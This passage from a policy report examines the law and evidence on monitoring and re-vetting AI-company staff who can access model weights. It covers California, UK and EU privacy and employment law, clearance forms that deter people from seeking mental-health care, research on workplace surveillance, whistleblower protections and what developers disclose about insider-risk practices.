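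Separate laws protect staff who report dangers. California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from those models and provides a civil penalty for noncompliance, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to anyone who confidentially discloses a trade secret to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. A file transfer that looks like theft in a log could therefore be a lawful report, and a company that punishes the sender before checking might break the law.

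### California's rules on employee data and AI decisions

The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees since January 2023. It applies to businesses with yearly revenue above about $26.6 million, among others. Covered businesses must tell staff what information they collect, why, and how long they keep it, and may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose. Staff can ask to see, correct or delete their data, though a company may keep what it needs for security. Regulations in force since January 2026 also require written risk assessments for some kinds of monitoring, including the use of software to observe employees systematically and infer how reliable they are.

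On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, which restricts the use of software to discipline or dismiss staff. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers systems that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgement. The law sets different duties depending on how much the employer relies on the software:

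- An employer may not rely solely on such a system for a disciplinary or termination decision.
- An employer that relies primarily on one must have a human corroborate the decision. It must also tell the employee in writing that it used the system, and describe the employee's own data on request.
- If the reviewer cannot corroborate the result, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

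A program that scores each engineer's likelihood of stealing weights would clearly fall under SB 947 if managers used the scores to dismiss people. A tool that blocks unauthorised copying probably would not, because the law excludes firewalls and tools for managing identity and access. It is less clear whether the law applies when a company suspends an engineer's access to weights because of her score. The law does not define a disciplinary decision, so a court might treat a short suspension of access on full pay as a precaution and permanent removal of that access as discipline.

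The human review may be weak, because a reviewer can corroborate a score with the same data that produced it and so might repeat the software's mistake. The law also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out. The civil penalty of $500 per violation is trivial for a large developer, although public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. Because the crimes in question are rare, nearly everyone a system flags is innocent, and this is a better reason than the penalty to review scores properly.

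SB 947 is much narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would have covered independent contractors and almost all employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). SB 947 also exempts systems a company needs to comply with certain federal defence or national security contracts, but only for the work those contracts cover.

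A companion law, AB 1883, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer an employee's emotional state, which rules out some products that claim to detect disgruntled insiders. Mondaq's *Three New California AI Statutes* (2026) lists the tools as audio, video, location, continuous time-tracking and electromagnetic tracking. By that description, the ban might not cover software that scans written messages for anger. Newsom has asked the legislature to refine the law, so its scope could change.

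### Bogdan Bărbulescu's messages

The leading European case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer in Bucharest whose employer asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. According to the judgment, he signed a copy of the rules in December 2006, but they did not mention monitoring.

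In early July 2007, the company circulated a notice saying that it would monitor employees' work and punish misconduct. Bărbulescu signed it between 3 and 13 July. From 5 to 13 July, the company recorded his messages in real time. On 13 July, managers asked him to explain why he had used the internet for personal purposes, and he replied that he had used Messenger only for work. Fifty minutes later, they confronted him with 45 pages of messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. The company dismissed him on 1 August.

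The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. In January 2016, a smaller panel of the European Court of Human Rights also ruled against Bărbulescu, by six votes to one. The court's Grand Chamber, which rehears important cases, reversed that ruling by 11 votes to six on 5 September 2017. It held that Romania had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

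The court accepted that a company may check whether its staff are doing their jobs, but wrote that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". It found against Romania, whose courts had not established whether Bărbulescu received notice before the recording began, or why the company needed to read the content of the messages. The court awarded him €1,365 for costs and no damages.

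The judgment affects companies because national courts must apply its principles when employees sue. The court that issued it belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, and its judgments bind the UK and all EU countries.

### Six tests for watching an engineer with weight access

The Grand Chamber listed six factors for national courts to weigh. The table applies them to two measures a developer might consider for the engineer.

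| Factor | Logging each time she copies weights | Reading all her messages on work systems |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | A clear policy before the logging starts | The policy must also warn her that someone may read the content |
| Extent of the intrusion | One kind of action on a few servers | Conversations with friends, doctors and union representatives |
| Legitimate reason | The weights are valuable and nobody can recall a copy | Needs a weightier reason, such as evidence against her |
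| Less intrusive alternative | Hard to think of one | Logs, or a search for particular files |
| Consequences for her | Usually a question from security staff | Exposure of private matters, and possibly dismissal |
| Safeguards | Few people can see the logs | Few readers, and approval for each search |

The logging passes fairly easily, but reading all messages would probably fail without a specific suspicion. The Romanian trial court had mentioned protecting trade secrets as a reason for monitoring. The Grand Chamber called that reason theoretical because nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu put any secrets at risk. A developer could cite the Ding case to argue that the danger is real for anyone who can copy its weights. This is a good argument for monitoring access to the weights, but a much weaker one for reading an engineer's personal messages.

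Employers can sometimes monitor staff secretly. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket hid cameras over its tills for ten days after large, unexplained losses. The Grand Chamber found no violation of Article 8, by 14 votes to three, although the cashiers had received no warning about those cameras. It relied on the manager's reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, the size of the losses and the short duration of the filming. An employer might be able to justify a similarly brief and targeted search if an employee's badge was used at a US office while their laptop connected from Beijing.

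### Consent and legitimate interests

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving. Both require a lawful basis for collecting personal data. Consent is one of the six lawful bases, but it must be freely given, and an employee who fears for her job is rarely free to refuse. *Know your data protection rights* (2021), a paper by the British trade union Community, quotes the EU's data protection regulators as finding employers' reliance on consent "problematic" for this reason.

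Consent also has a practical weakness, because employees must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it, without penalty. If a developer relied on consent to log access to its weights, an engineer planning to steal them could first withdraw her consent. US law takes nearly the opposite approach. In *Kelchner*, the Pennsylvania case on background reports, an employer lawfully dismissed someone for refusing to sign an authorization.

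Most private employers in Europe rely on legitimate interests instead. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, sets out three tests for this basis in *Data protection and monitoring workers*. The employer needs a legitimate purpose, the monitoring must be necessary for that purpose, and the employee's interests must not outweigh it. The balance depends partly on what staff would reasonably expect. Under the guidance, a miner might wear a tracking device underground, but an office worker would not expect to wear one. An engineer who can copy a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars should likewise expect closer monitoring on the servers that hold it than in common areas such as the canteen.

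Employers need an additional justification to handle special category data, which includes health, political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin and trade union membership. The ICO gives the example of a bank that monitors all its email to detect fraud and protect commercial secrets. The monitoring is likely to capture messages to union representatives or occupational health staff, so the bank must plan for special category data even if it has no interest in it. Questions about an engineer's foreign friends can cause the same difficulty if the answers reveal her ethnicity or politics.

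### Impact assessments and criminal records

An employer must complete a data protection impact assessment before it starts monitoring that is likely to put employees' rights at high risk. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, the assessment must describe the monitoring and its purpose, show that it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to employees, and set out how the employer will reduce them. If the risk would remain high despite those measures, the employer must consult the regulator before the monitoring begins. *ICO Publishes Guidance on Monitoring Workers*, by the law firm HFW, gives the monitoring of emails and messages as an example that calls for an assessment.

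For the engineer, a good assessment would name the servers and actions that the company logs. It would explain why simpler controls are not enough, estimate how many innocent people the alerts will flag, and state who reviews the alerts and when the company deletes the data. The Grand Chamber called the Romanian appeal court's reasoning "somewhat formal and theoretical", and an assessment that only asserted the importance of national security would have the same fault.

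Article 10 of the GDPR permits the use of criminal records only under the control of official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A developer therefore needs legal authorisation to buy monthly arrest alerts on its staff in Paris or Berlin, and an employee's consent is enough only if national law accepts it. In the UK, the employer must identify a specific condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 that permits it to use the records. Employers there can request a basic check, which shows recent or serious convictions, for any job. More detailed checks are available only for listed occupations, which do not include working on model weights.

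National laws within the EU add further limits. In Germany, a works council elected by staff must normally agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. A developer with offices in several countries might therefore use the same logging software everywhere but have to negotiate its settings with the works council in Germany.

The EU and the UK have also diverged on automated decisions. With a few exceptions, the GDPR protects employees from decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect them. Brightmine's *Data protection* notes that the UK removed its restrictions on such decisions from 5 February 2026, though employers must still have safeguards. California was tightening its law that year.

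### Guidance for British employers

The ICO published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. ICO (2023) summarises the main duties, which include telling workers about monitoring in a way they can easily understand, using the least intrusive means and keeping only relevant information. In one of the guidance's examples, an employer discovers that a few remote workers started later than their timesheets showed and responds by giving senior managers access to automatic webcam images. The ICO considers this likely to be unlawful because the employer could instead compare login times with timesheets and ask workers about any differences.

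Workers can also request the personal information that monitoring has collected about them. This right resembles the disclosure duties in California that Tom Lyons wants Congress to override. However, UK law lets an employer withhold information if releasing it would be likely to hinder the prevention or detection of crime. Employers can use this exemption to protect a live investigation, but it doesn't let them keep every routine check secret.

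UK government security guidance also encourages employers to pay attention to staff after hiring. The Cabinet Office's *Maintaining Security Clearances Staff guidance* (2015) says that vetting gives only a snapshot of a person, so organisations need to maintain their confidence in people afterwards. Its companion, *Maintaining Security Clearances Managers guidance* (2015), asks managers to get to know their staff, recognise changes in behaviour and, where appropriate, deal with concerns by talking to the person. Teixeira's supervisors talked to him about their concerns, but he continued to leak classified documents.

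Both documents concern staff with security clearances. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the security service MI5, also advises private companies. Its guide *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014) covers line management, access controls, reporting, monitoring, investigations and what to do when people leave. NPSA's *Ongoing personnel security infographic* (2015) says that line managers are often the first to notice unusual behaviour, and recommends confidential reporting and access based on a person's role. NPSA's *Monitoring review* suggests combining subtle changes in someone's computer use with information from other parts of the organisation.

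That last suggestion could detect a case like Ding's, in which the uploads, the absence and the outside job were separate facts. But it also creates the detailed personal file that data protection law is meant to limit. NPSA's advice gives employers no extra legal powers, so a company that follows it still needs a lawful basis and, very likely, an impact assessment. A company can most easily follow both sets of guidance if it routinely monitors only access to the weights and combines other information about a person only once it has a specific concern.

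### Six measures in three jurisdictions

The table below simplifies the law as of early October 2026 and is not legal advice. The US column combines federal and California law, and other states can differ. Several of the UK and EU entries are matters of judgement, because the law there sets tests of necessity and proportionality instead of listing permitted measures.

| Measure for staff with weight access | US (California) | UK | EU |
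|---|---|---|---|
| Log who opens or copies the weights | Generally allowed | Allowed with conditions | Allowed with conditions |
| Read messages on company systems | Allowed with conditions, mainly notice or consent | Allowed with conditions, including a strong reason | Allowed with conditions, including a strong reason |
| Demand access to private social media accounts | Generally barred | Generally barred | Generally barred |
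| Ask everyone about outside jobs and foreign approaches | Generally allowed | Allowed with conditions | Allowed with conditions |
| Ask everyone routine questions about mental illness | Generally barred | Generally barred | Generally barred |
| Repeat criminal-record checks | Allowed with conditions | Allowed with conditions | Generally barred unless national law authorises them |

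## Effects of continuous vetting on trust, help-seeking and research culture

An employee who fears losing her access has a reason to hide depression, debt or doubts about her employer's conduct. The US government has long dealt with this problem among people with security clearances. It asks them about their mental health, which US law bars most private employers from doing routinely.

### The mental-health question on the clearance form

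Applicants for a security clearance used to have to report, under Question 21 of Standard Form 86, any consultation in the previous seven years with a health professional about an emotional or mental condition. They could leave out marital, family or grief counselling unless a court had ordered it or it concerned violence by them. Troops said in surveys that answering "yes" could jeopardise their clearances, according to Dyess Air Force Base's *Security clearance question on mental health changed*. In April 2008 the Pentagon therefore exempted care related to service in a combat zone.

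In 2013 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, added an exemption for victims of sexual assault to Question 21 of the security clearance form, as Pellerin reported in *Revised security question helps sexual assault victims*. In *Revised Instructions for Completing Question 21, Standard Form 86*, Clapper also told agencies that they could not refuse a clearance because of counselling alone.

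Applicants still had to report most other visits to a therapist. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2015) quotes a PERSEREC report saying that the question's wording might discourage people from getting treatment they needed and that it "likely misses other at-risk individuals". Someone who was seriously ill but had avoided doctors could truthfully answer no.

In November 2016 Clapper shifted the focus of the mental health question from whether applicants had sought help to whether they had a condition that could affect eligibility, according to HPRC's *Security clearances and mental health*. Applicants now report a court finding of incompetence, court-ordered care, a psychiatric hospital stay, certain diagnoses, and any condition that substantially harms their judgement. The form's seven listed diagnoses do not include depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder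 (PTSD), according to Jones in *SF-86 Section 21*. The newer Personnel Vetting Questionnaire limits the questions on hospital stays and treatment to the past five years, according to the Department of War's *Get the Facts About Mental Health and Security Clearances*.

An engineer who sees a counsellor for mild depression would now usually have nothing to report. The exception is the last item, which requires her to decide whether her own judgement is sound. That is hard for someone who is unwell, and a frightened person may wrongly answer either yes or no.

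### The recorded risk and the feared one

DCSA (2024) counted 7,707,459 clearance actions from roughly 2012 to 2023, of which 142,336 involved a psychological issue. DCSA denied or revoked 1,165 clearances in cases that combined psychological and other concerns. Jones reports another 178 denials or revocations on psychological grounds alone. According to DCSA, no one lost or failed to gain a clearance solely for seeking care.

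Of the 142,336 cases involving psychological issues, about 0.9 percent ended in a denial or revocation, and about one in 800 did so on psychological grounds alone. For someone with a psychological issue, these rates are a better guide than the Department of War's figure of barely 0.01 percent. The Department describes that figure as the share that the 1,165 cases make up of those that ended in denial or revocation, but it is actually their share of all 7.7 million actions, most of which concerned people with no psychological issue.

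Earlier counts were lower. DCSA's *Mental health and your security clearance eligibility* reports 62 denials and revocations on psychological grounds for 2012 to 2020, and Center for Deployment Psychology's *By The Numbers* (2024) cites 68 since 2012, from a November 2023 Military Times article. The jump from 68 to 178 in a few months probably reflects a change in definition, and all of these counts are very small.

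The figures leave out some of what people fear. An earlier edition of DCSA's fact sheet includes "loss of jurisdiction" among the actions it counts, which generally means DCSA closed a case because the person no longer needed a clearance. If an employer let someone go while her case was open, her case might never be counted as a denial. The figures also omit delays and temporary suspensions. Investigators can ask a person's doctor for an opinion, request medical records and sometimes ask for an independent psychological evaluation. Many people would want to avoid that even if they expected to keep their clearance.

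The best-known figure on this fear comes from *Invisible Wounds of War* (2008), for which RAND surveyed 1,965 people who had served in Afghanistan or Iraq. Among those who probably had PTSD or depression, about 44 percent said the risk of being denied a clearance could keep them from getting help. The survey predates all the changes to Question 21 described above, and not all respondents held or needed a clearance. But the fear seems to have outlasted the old wording. Military Times' *Mental health doesn't cost troops security clearances* (2023) described "persistent fears in the ranks", and DCSA was still trying to correct them in 2024.

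The 44 percent is the share of people who worry, and the 0.9 percent is the share of cases that end badly, so the gap between them does not show how far people exaggerate the danger. A one in 100 chance of losing a career could reasonably worry almost everyone. Still, much of the fear probably concerns ordinary counselling, which DCSA no longer asks about in most cases. Staff at a private developer that never asks about counselling could have the same fear if they assume the company will find out.

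### Airline pilots who avoid doctors

Pilots cannot fly without a medical certificate, and many avoid care to protect it. *Mental health of airline pilots in France* describes an anonymous online survey of 1,220 pilots. About 28 percent did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing the certificate. But 54 percent said they would report symptoms if a procedure ensured that their careers would not suffer.

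William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 pilots in the United States for *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots* (2022). Fifty-six percent had at some point avoided health care because they feared losing their certificates, and 27 percent had withheld or misstated information on a health questionnaire. These figures cover physical as well as mental health, and pilots with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. *Alcohol, Cancer, Neurobiology, and Aviation Safety* describes similar avoidance among US military aviators.

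*Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots* reports that depression is about as common among pilots as in the general population, but few pilots with depression disclose it. Pilots also tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about their colleagues'. These tendencies are a problem for any scheme that relies on self-reporting. They modestly support the nuclear industry's approach of training colleagues to notice changes, provided that colleagues can raise a worry without ending someone's career.

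Concealing medical problems from an employer can be catastrophic. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, deliberately crashed an airliner, killing all 150 people on board, including himself. Doctors had judged him unfit to work, and he had hidden this from the airline. French investigators listed his fear of losing his licence and income among the likely reasons for his silence.

Pilots' fears are better founded than those of most cleared staff. A pilot who reports depression can be grounded for months while the regulator reviews the case, even if she eventually flies again. An AI developer would recreate this problem if it suspended weight access whenever an employee disclosed a personal difficulty. Requiring a second person to approve the employee's work for a few weeks would penalize honesty much less.

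### Monitoring, stress and rule-breaking

Most research on how staff react to surveillance concerns electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to record how people do their jobs. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples totalling 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring was associated with higher stress regardless of its form, though staff had better attitudes where it was more open and less invasive.

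Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found similar results across 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*. The two reviews probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The table gives the correlations that Siegel and colleagues found, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | People | Correlation with monitoring (95% interval) | In laboratories | In workplaces |
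|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 3,258 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Stress | 8,194 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Performance | 9,497 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Misconduct at work | 2,815 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | Too few studies | Not given separately |

These effects are small. Suppose an employer monitors half its staff, and half of all staff count as highly stressed. A correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 55 or 56 percent of the monitored staff were highly stressed, compared with 44 or 45 percent of the others.

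It is also unclear how much of the stress comes from the monitoring. Laboratory experiments, which can establish causes, found no effect on stress, but a session of a few minutes may be too short to produce one. Most of the workplace studies compared different people or relied on questionnaires, and employers may monitor stressful jobs, such as those in call centres, more than others. Stress was clearly higher where the monitoring system gave staff feedback on their work (0.27), so part of the strain may come from constant appraisal.

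The result for misconduct calls for even more caution because it rests on 11 samples and mostly on what staff said about their own or their colleagues' misconduct. Employers may also install monitoring because people are already breaking the rules. The true relationship appears to vary a lot between workplaces. If it follows a bell curve with the spread that Siegel and colleagues estimate, monitoring would be associated with *less* misconduct in almost three workplaces out of ten.

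EQ Consultants' *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules* (2022) reprints a summary by Chase Thiel and colleagues of their research. They first surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that monitored staff were much more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and damage or steal office equipment. To test whether monitoring was the cause, they gave 200 other employees a series of tasks and a chance to cheat, after telling half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance. That group was more likely to cheat. The researchers' explanation is that people feel less responsible for their own conduct when they know they are being watched. The effect was weaker among those who thought their employer treated them fairly.

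This warning is useful, but cheating on a short task is very different from stealing model weights. There is also evidence that monitoring can reduce theft, as IFSEC Global acknowledges in its account of Thiel's work. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 US restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions by waiters. In *Cleaning House* (2015), they reported that the losses they could identify as theft fell by about 22 percent, while revenue rose by about 7 percent. The software was designed to detect the specific behaviour the owners wanted to stop.

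Monitoring one behaviour may do little to improve others. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked some students' work for mistakes. The checks made the students less punctual and made no difference to theft; 10 percent of the students stole. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes a 2020 study in which electronically monitored lorry drivers kept to the daily limit on driving hours more often but crashed more.

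Newer studies have mixed results. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) surveyed 223 employees in China twice and found that monitoring was associated with better performance. *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* (Kala and Lyons, 2025) used a stronger design, randomly assigning surveillance to workers in an online labour market. Surveillance had no significant effect on average performance, but output fell when the employer introduced or removed it without linking the decision to the worker's own performance.

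### How much of this applies to vetting

Unlike performance monitoring, which measures how much work someone does, security vetting assesses whether they can be trusted, and most of it happens out of sight. A call-centre worker sees her score every day, but the engineer with a debt in month 14 would not notice the monthly query of her credit file. An AI developer can therefore learn little about record alerts from the findings on feedback and performance targets. The finding that monitoring does not raise output is irrelevant, because vetting is not meant to make staff work faster.

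On the other hand, staff can lose their jobs over a vetting decision, and an accusation of disloyalty hurts more than a poor productivity score, so the effect on trust could be larger than any in the table. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) deals with security monitoring and notes that employees often see it as a sign of distrust. But it analyses cases under privacy law, so it cannot show how common that reaction is. No published study appears to have measured trust before and after staff joined a continuous vetting programme.

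The monitoring in the restaurant study is probably the closest match for logs of who copies model weights, because both are designed to detect one kind of theft in the place where it would happen. Thiel's explanation might also apply to such logs, because an engineer who believes software will catch every mistake may feel less need to be careful.

### Scientists of Chinese descent after the China Initiative

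The US Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to combat economic espionage and ended it in February 2022. In several of its cases, prosecutors accused academics of failing to disclose ties to China but not of spying. They charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, over such ties in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), they reported that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had won federal grants, 45 percent now avoided applying for them, and most of that group feared legal trouble over mistakes on the forms.

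The sample was not random. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the initiative, was involved in the survey, and frightened scientists had more reason to respond. The researchers also had no earlier survey or matching group of other scientists for comparison. The answers could partly reflect hostility towards Asian Americans during the pandemic, or worse relations between the US and China. Thinking about leaving is much more common than leaving. Xie's team did find, from the addresses on scientific papers, that a growing number of Chinese-origin scientists had moved from the US to China, but Chinese universities were recruiting heavily at the time.

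The survey is therefore good evidence that many scientists were afraid, but weak evidence of how many were or how much of their fear the initiative caused. The fear of making mistakes on forms is the most relevant to AI developers, because requiring staff to report foreign contacts creates the same risk. An engineer might forget to report a cousin's new job at a state-owned company, then worry that admitting it late would look like deceit.

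AI developers have a lot to lose if such staff leave. Using papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022, the think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38 percent of the top researchers at US institutions came from China, slightly more than came from the United States. Some campaigners see foreign staff mainly as a danger. After the arrest at OpenAI, Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that AI companies faced fewer federal safeguards than other industries and called this a national security threat, according to Mint. A developer that responded by questioning only its foreign staff would risk a discrimination lawsuit and the kind of fear that Xie found.

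### Open discussion and whistleblowing at AI developers

AI researchers often depend on seeing each other's unfinished work, and Reuters has described how openly OpenAI's staff share information inside the company. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to support a culture of open criticism, offer an anonymous way to raise concerns and promise not to retaliate. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial.

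A month earlier, OpenAI had dropped exit agreements under which departing staff could lose vested shares if they criticised the company. Later that year, it published a policy on raising concerns. Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to an anonymous channel for staff to report breaches of the policy. There is little public evidence of how often staff use these channels or what happens to those who do.

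A lawful report can look like theft in the logs, so insider-risk teams and whistleblowers can easily come into conflict. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak, says he was warned earlier for sending board members a memo that criticised the company's security. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, but colleagues who heard his account may have become more cautious about writing such memos.

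In a better-documented case, the New York Times reported in 2012 that the US Food and Drug Administration had monitored the computers of five of its scientists while it looked for the source of a leak about medical devices. The monitoring software captured their messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists, including complaints that the agency was approving unsafe devices. The health department's inspector general later found that the agency had reasonable concerns about a leak, but that managers had not first considered whether such intrusive monitoring was appropriate and lawful.

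Detailed access logs weaken a whistleblower's anonymity even if nobody intends to identify them. Suppose 400 employees could open a safety report, 15 of them did, and an anonymous complaint quotes from it. Anyone who can search the logs can cut the list of likely authors from 400 to 15. If only two of those 15 have ever criticised the company's safety work, suspicion would probably fall on them.

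California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But its protections cover only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who runs the servers that hold the weights might fall outside them. A broader California law protects almost any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities or to a superior, but it might not help someone who reports a danger that no law prohibits.

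A developer can reduce the conflict by keeping the reporting channel off the systems that its insider-risk team can search. It could also require approval from someone outside that team before anyone looks up who opened a document named in a complaint. The team would still need a way to investigate a thief who files a complaint as cover. An outside lawyer could review the logs and tell the company only whether they show theft of weights.

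### Positive incentives

In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Andrew Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argue that employers rely too much on monitoring and punishment, which can aggravate the grievances behind some insider attacks. They recommend giving staff reasons to want to protect their employer, such as engaging work, good relationships with colleagues and a sense that the organisation supports them. An employer might provide that support through fair pay decisions, help in a personal crisis and managers who deal with complaints promptly.

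In a small survey by Moore's team, organisations that gave staff more support reported less insider misbehaviour. The team called the research exploratory, and it is uncertain which causes which, since an organisation with few problems can more easily support its staff. Positive incentives would also do little about someone like Ana Montes, who was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency.

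Jerald Greenberg's *Employee theft as a reaction to underpayment inequity* (1990), a study of three US factories with the same owner, supports part of the argument. Two of the factories cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks. A senior manager explained the reasons at length and with evident regret at one, while staff at the other got a brief announcement. Theft rose much more at the factory with the brief announcement. Each group had only one factory, so other differences between the factories could have caused this result, but the study measured actual theft, which few others do.

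In the best recent experiment, *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025) asked staff at a large German bakery chain which of their required checklists were slow and useless. The company then removed two of them from a random half of its shops. Sales rose, far fewer shop managers quit, and measurable workplace problems did not increase. Staff did not appear to spend more time on production, so the benefits seem to have come from greater trust and commitment.

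All the benefits came in shops where regional managers had predicted that removing the checklists would work, and the company kept another checklist that helped coordinate production. An AI developer could also remove some controls and keep others. It could ask staff with weight access which controls they find pointless, compare their answers with what its security team has learned from each control, and drop those that staff find pointless and that have taught the team nothing. It should be more cautious than the bakery company, because a control against a rare theft might detect nothing for years and still be worth keeping.

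### Making vetting less harmful

Publishing the criteria for losing access is one of the better supported ways to limit the damage. Ravid and colleagues found better attitudes where monitoring was transparent, and Kala and Lyons showed by experiment that an explanation can matter more than the surveillance itself. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) recommends making the rules clear enough that people see an electronic system as replacing human surveillance rather than adding to it. None of this is evidence about vetting itself, but a developer can still tell engineers in advance that a single missed payment will lead to an offer of help, not loss of access. Publishing the exact threshold for a copying alert would be unwise, because a thief could stay just below it.

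Some evidence also supports keeping vetting separate from performance review. FAU's *Article published* (2025) summarises a study in which Wolff, Niessen and colleagues asked 886 people to imagine different monitoring systems. Participants felt a greater invasion of privacy, were more anxious about being judged and were less willing to accept the system if managers could see the data. Real employees may react differently once a system has been running for a year. Strict separation would also have a drawback, because in the Teixeira case supervisors knew things that the security office needed to know. A sensible rule would let managers send concerns to the vetting team but keep credit reports and alerts away from the people who decide pay and promotion.

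Most of the evidence for confidential support is about what people say they would do, as in the French pilots' survey. A developer could pay for an outside counselling service that reports only how many people used it, except when someone's life is in imminent danger. The developer would then learn nothing about most of its staff's personal crises. That is a loss for security, but without such a service an employee may hide the crisis anyway and get no help.

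The main reason to let staff appeal vetting decisions is fairness, and a practical reason is that reviewers make mistakes. Thiel found that a sense of fair treatment weakens the effect of monitoring on cheating, which gives some indirect support for appeals. Researchers do not seem to have compared vetting programmes with and without an appeal.

An AI developer could try to fill some of these gaps by surveying staff anonymously before and after it introduces repeat checks. It would need about 650 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation as small as the 0.11 between monitoring and stress, but RAND would let no more than 50 people work with the weights directly. A single company could therefore detect a collapse in trust but would probably miss a modest decline, which developers could measure only by pooling anonymous results.

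## Reassessing AI staff who can reach model weights

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to invest in safeguards against insiders who might steal or misuse unreleased model weights. Each company could choose its own safeguards, so one that only checks people before hiring them could claim to have kept the promise. Regulators, senators and security researchers have since put forward more specific measures, but none of those with legal force clearly requires a developer to check anyone more than once.

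### What developers disclose

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that OpenAI's policy on severe risks calls for safeguards that can withstand malicious people inside and outside the company. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that "sophisticated insiders" were still out of scope for AI Safety Level 3, one of its security standards, because stopping them would take more investment than it had yet made. Google DeepMind's framework describes protections for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control, a danger that comes from the model rather than from staff. None of these statements covers whether the company rechecks employees after hiring them.

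Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators how they check applicants for high-risk jobs, how they review staff who behave worryingly, and how many people they flag. They say their recommendations on insider threats go beyond current industry practice, which suggests that developers report little about vetting of any kind. Their list includes checks before hiring but does not mention repeating them. They also advise developers to send this information to regulators in confidence, since it could help a malicious insider. A company could therefore have a thorough programme of repeat checks and publish nothing about it.

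California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use of their models, but neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan.

In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had increased their vetting of existing staff as well as recruits because of worries about Chinese espionage. OpenAI also advertised that year for investigators to look for insider threats by combining data from several sources, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. In June 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI had cut staff from its insider-risk team. The cuts do not show whether OpenAI changed its background checks, which another team or an outside supplier might run.

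More recently, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that staff had warned its leaders and board about lax security, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. They said anyone who could open the company's code could see technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and other attackers. One source said that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure. The critics are unnamed and their complaint is about code, not weights, but it bears on vetting because a company can't reserve careful checks for a small group until it has limited access to that group.

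### Two proposals that include repeat checks

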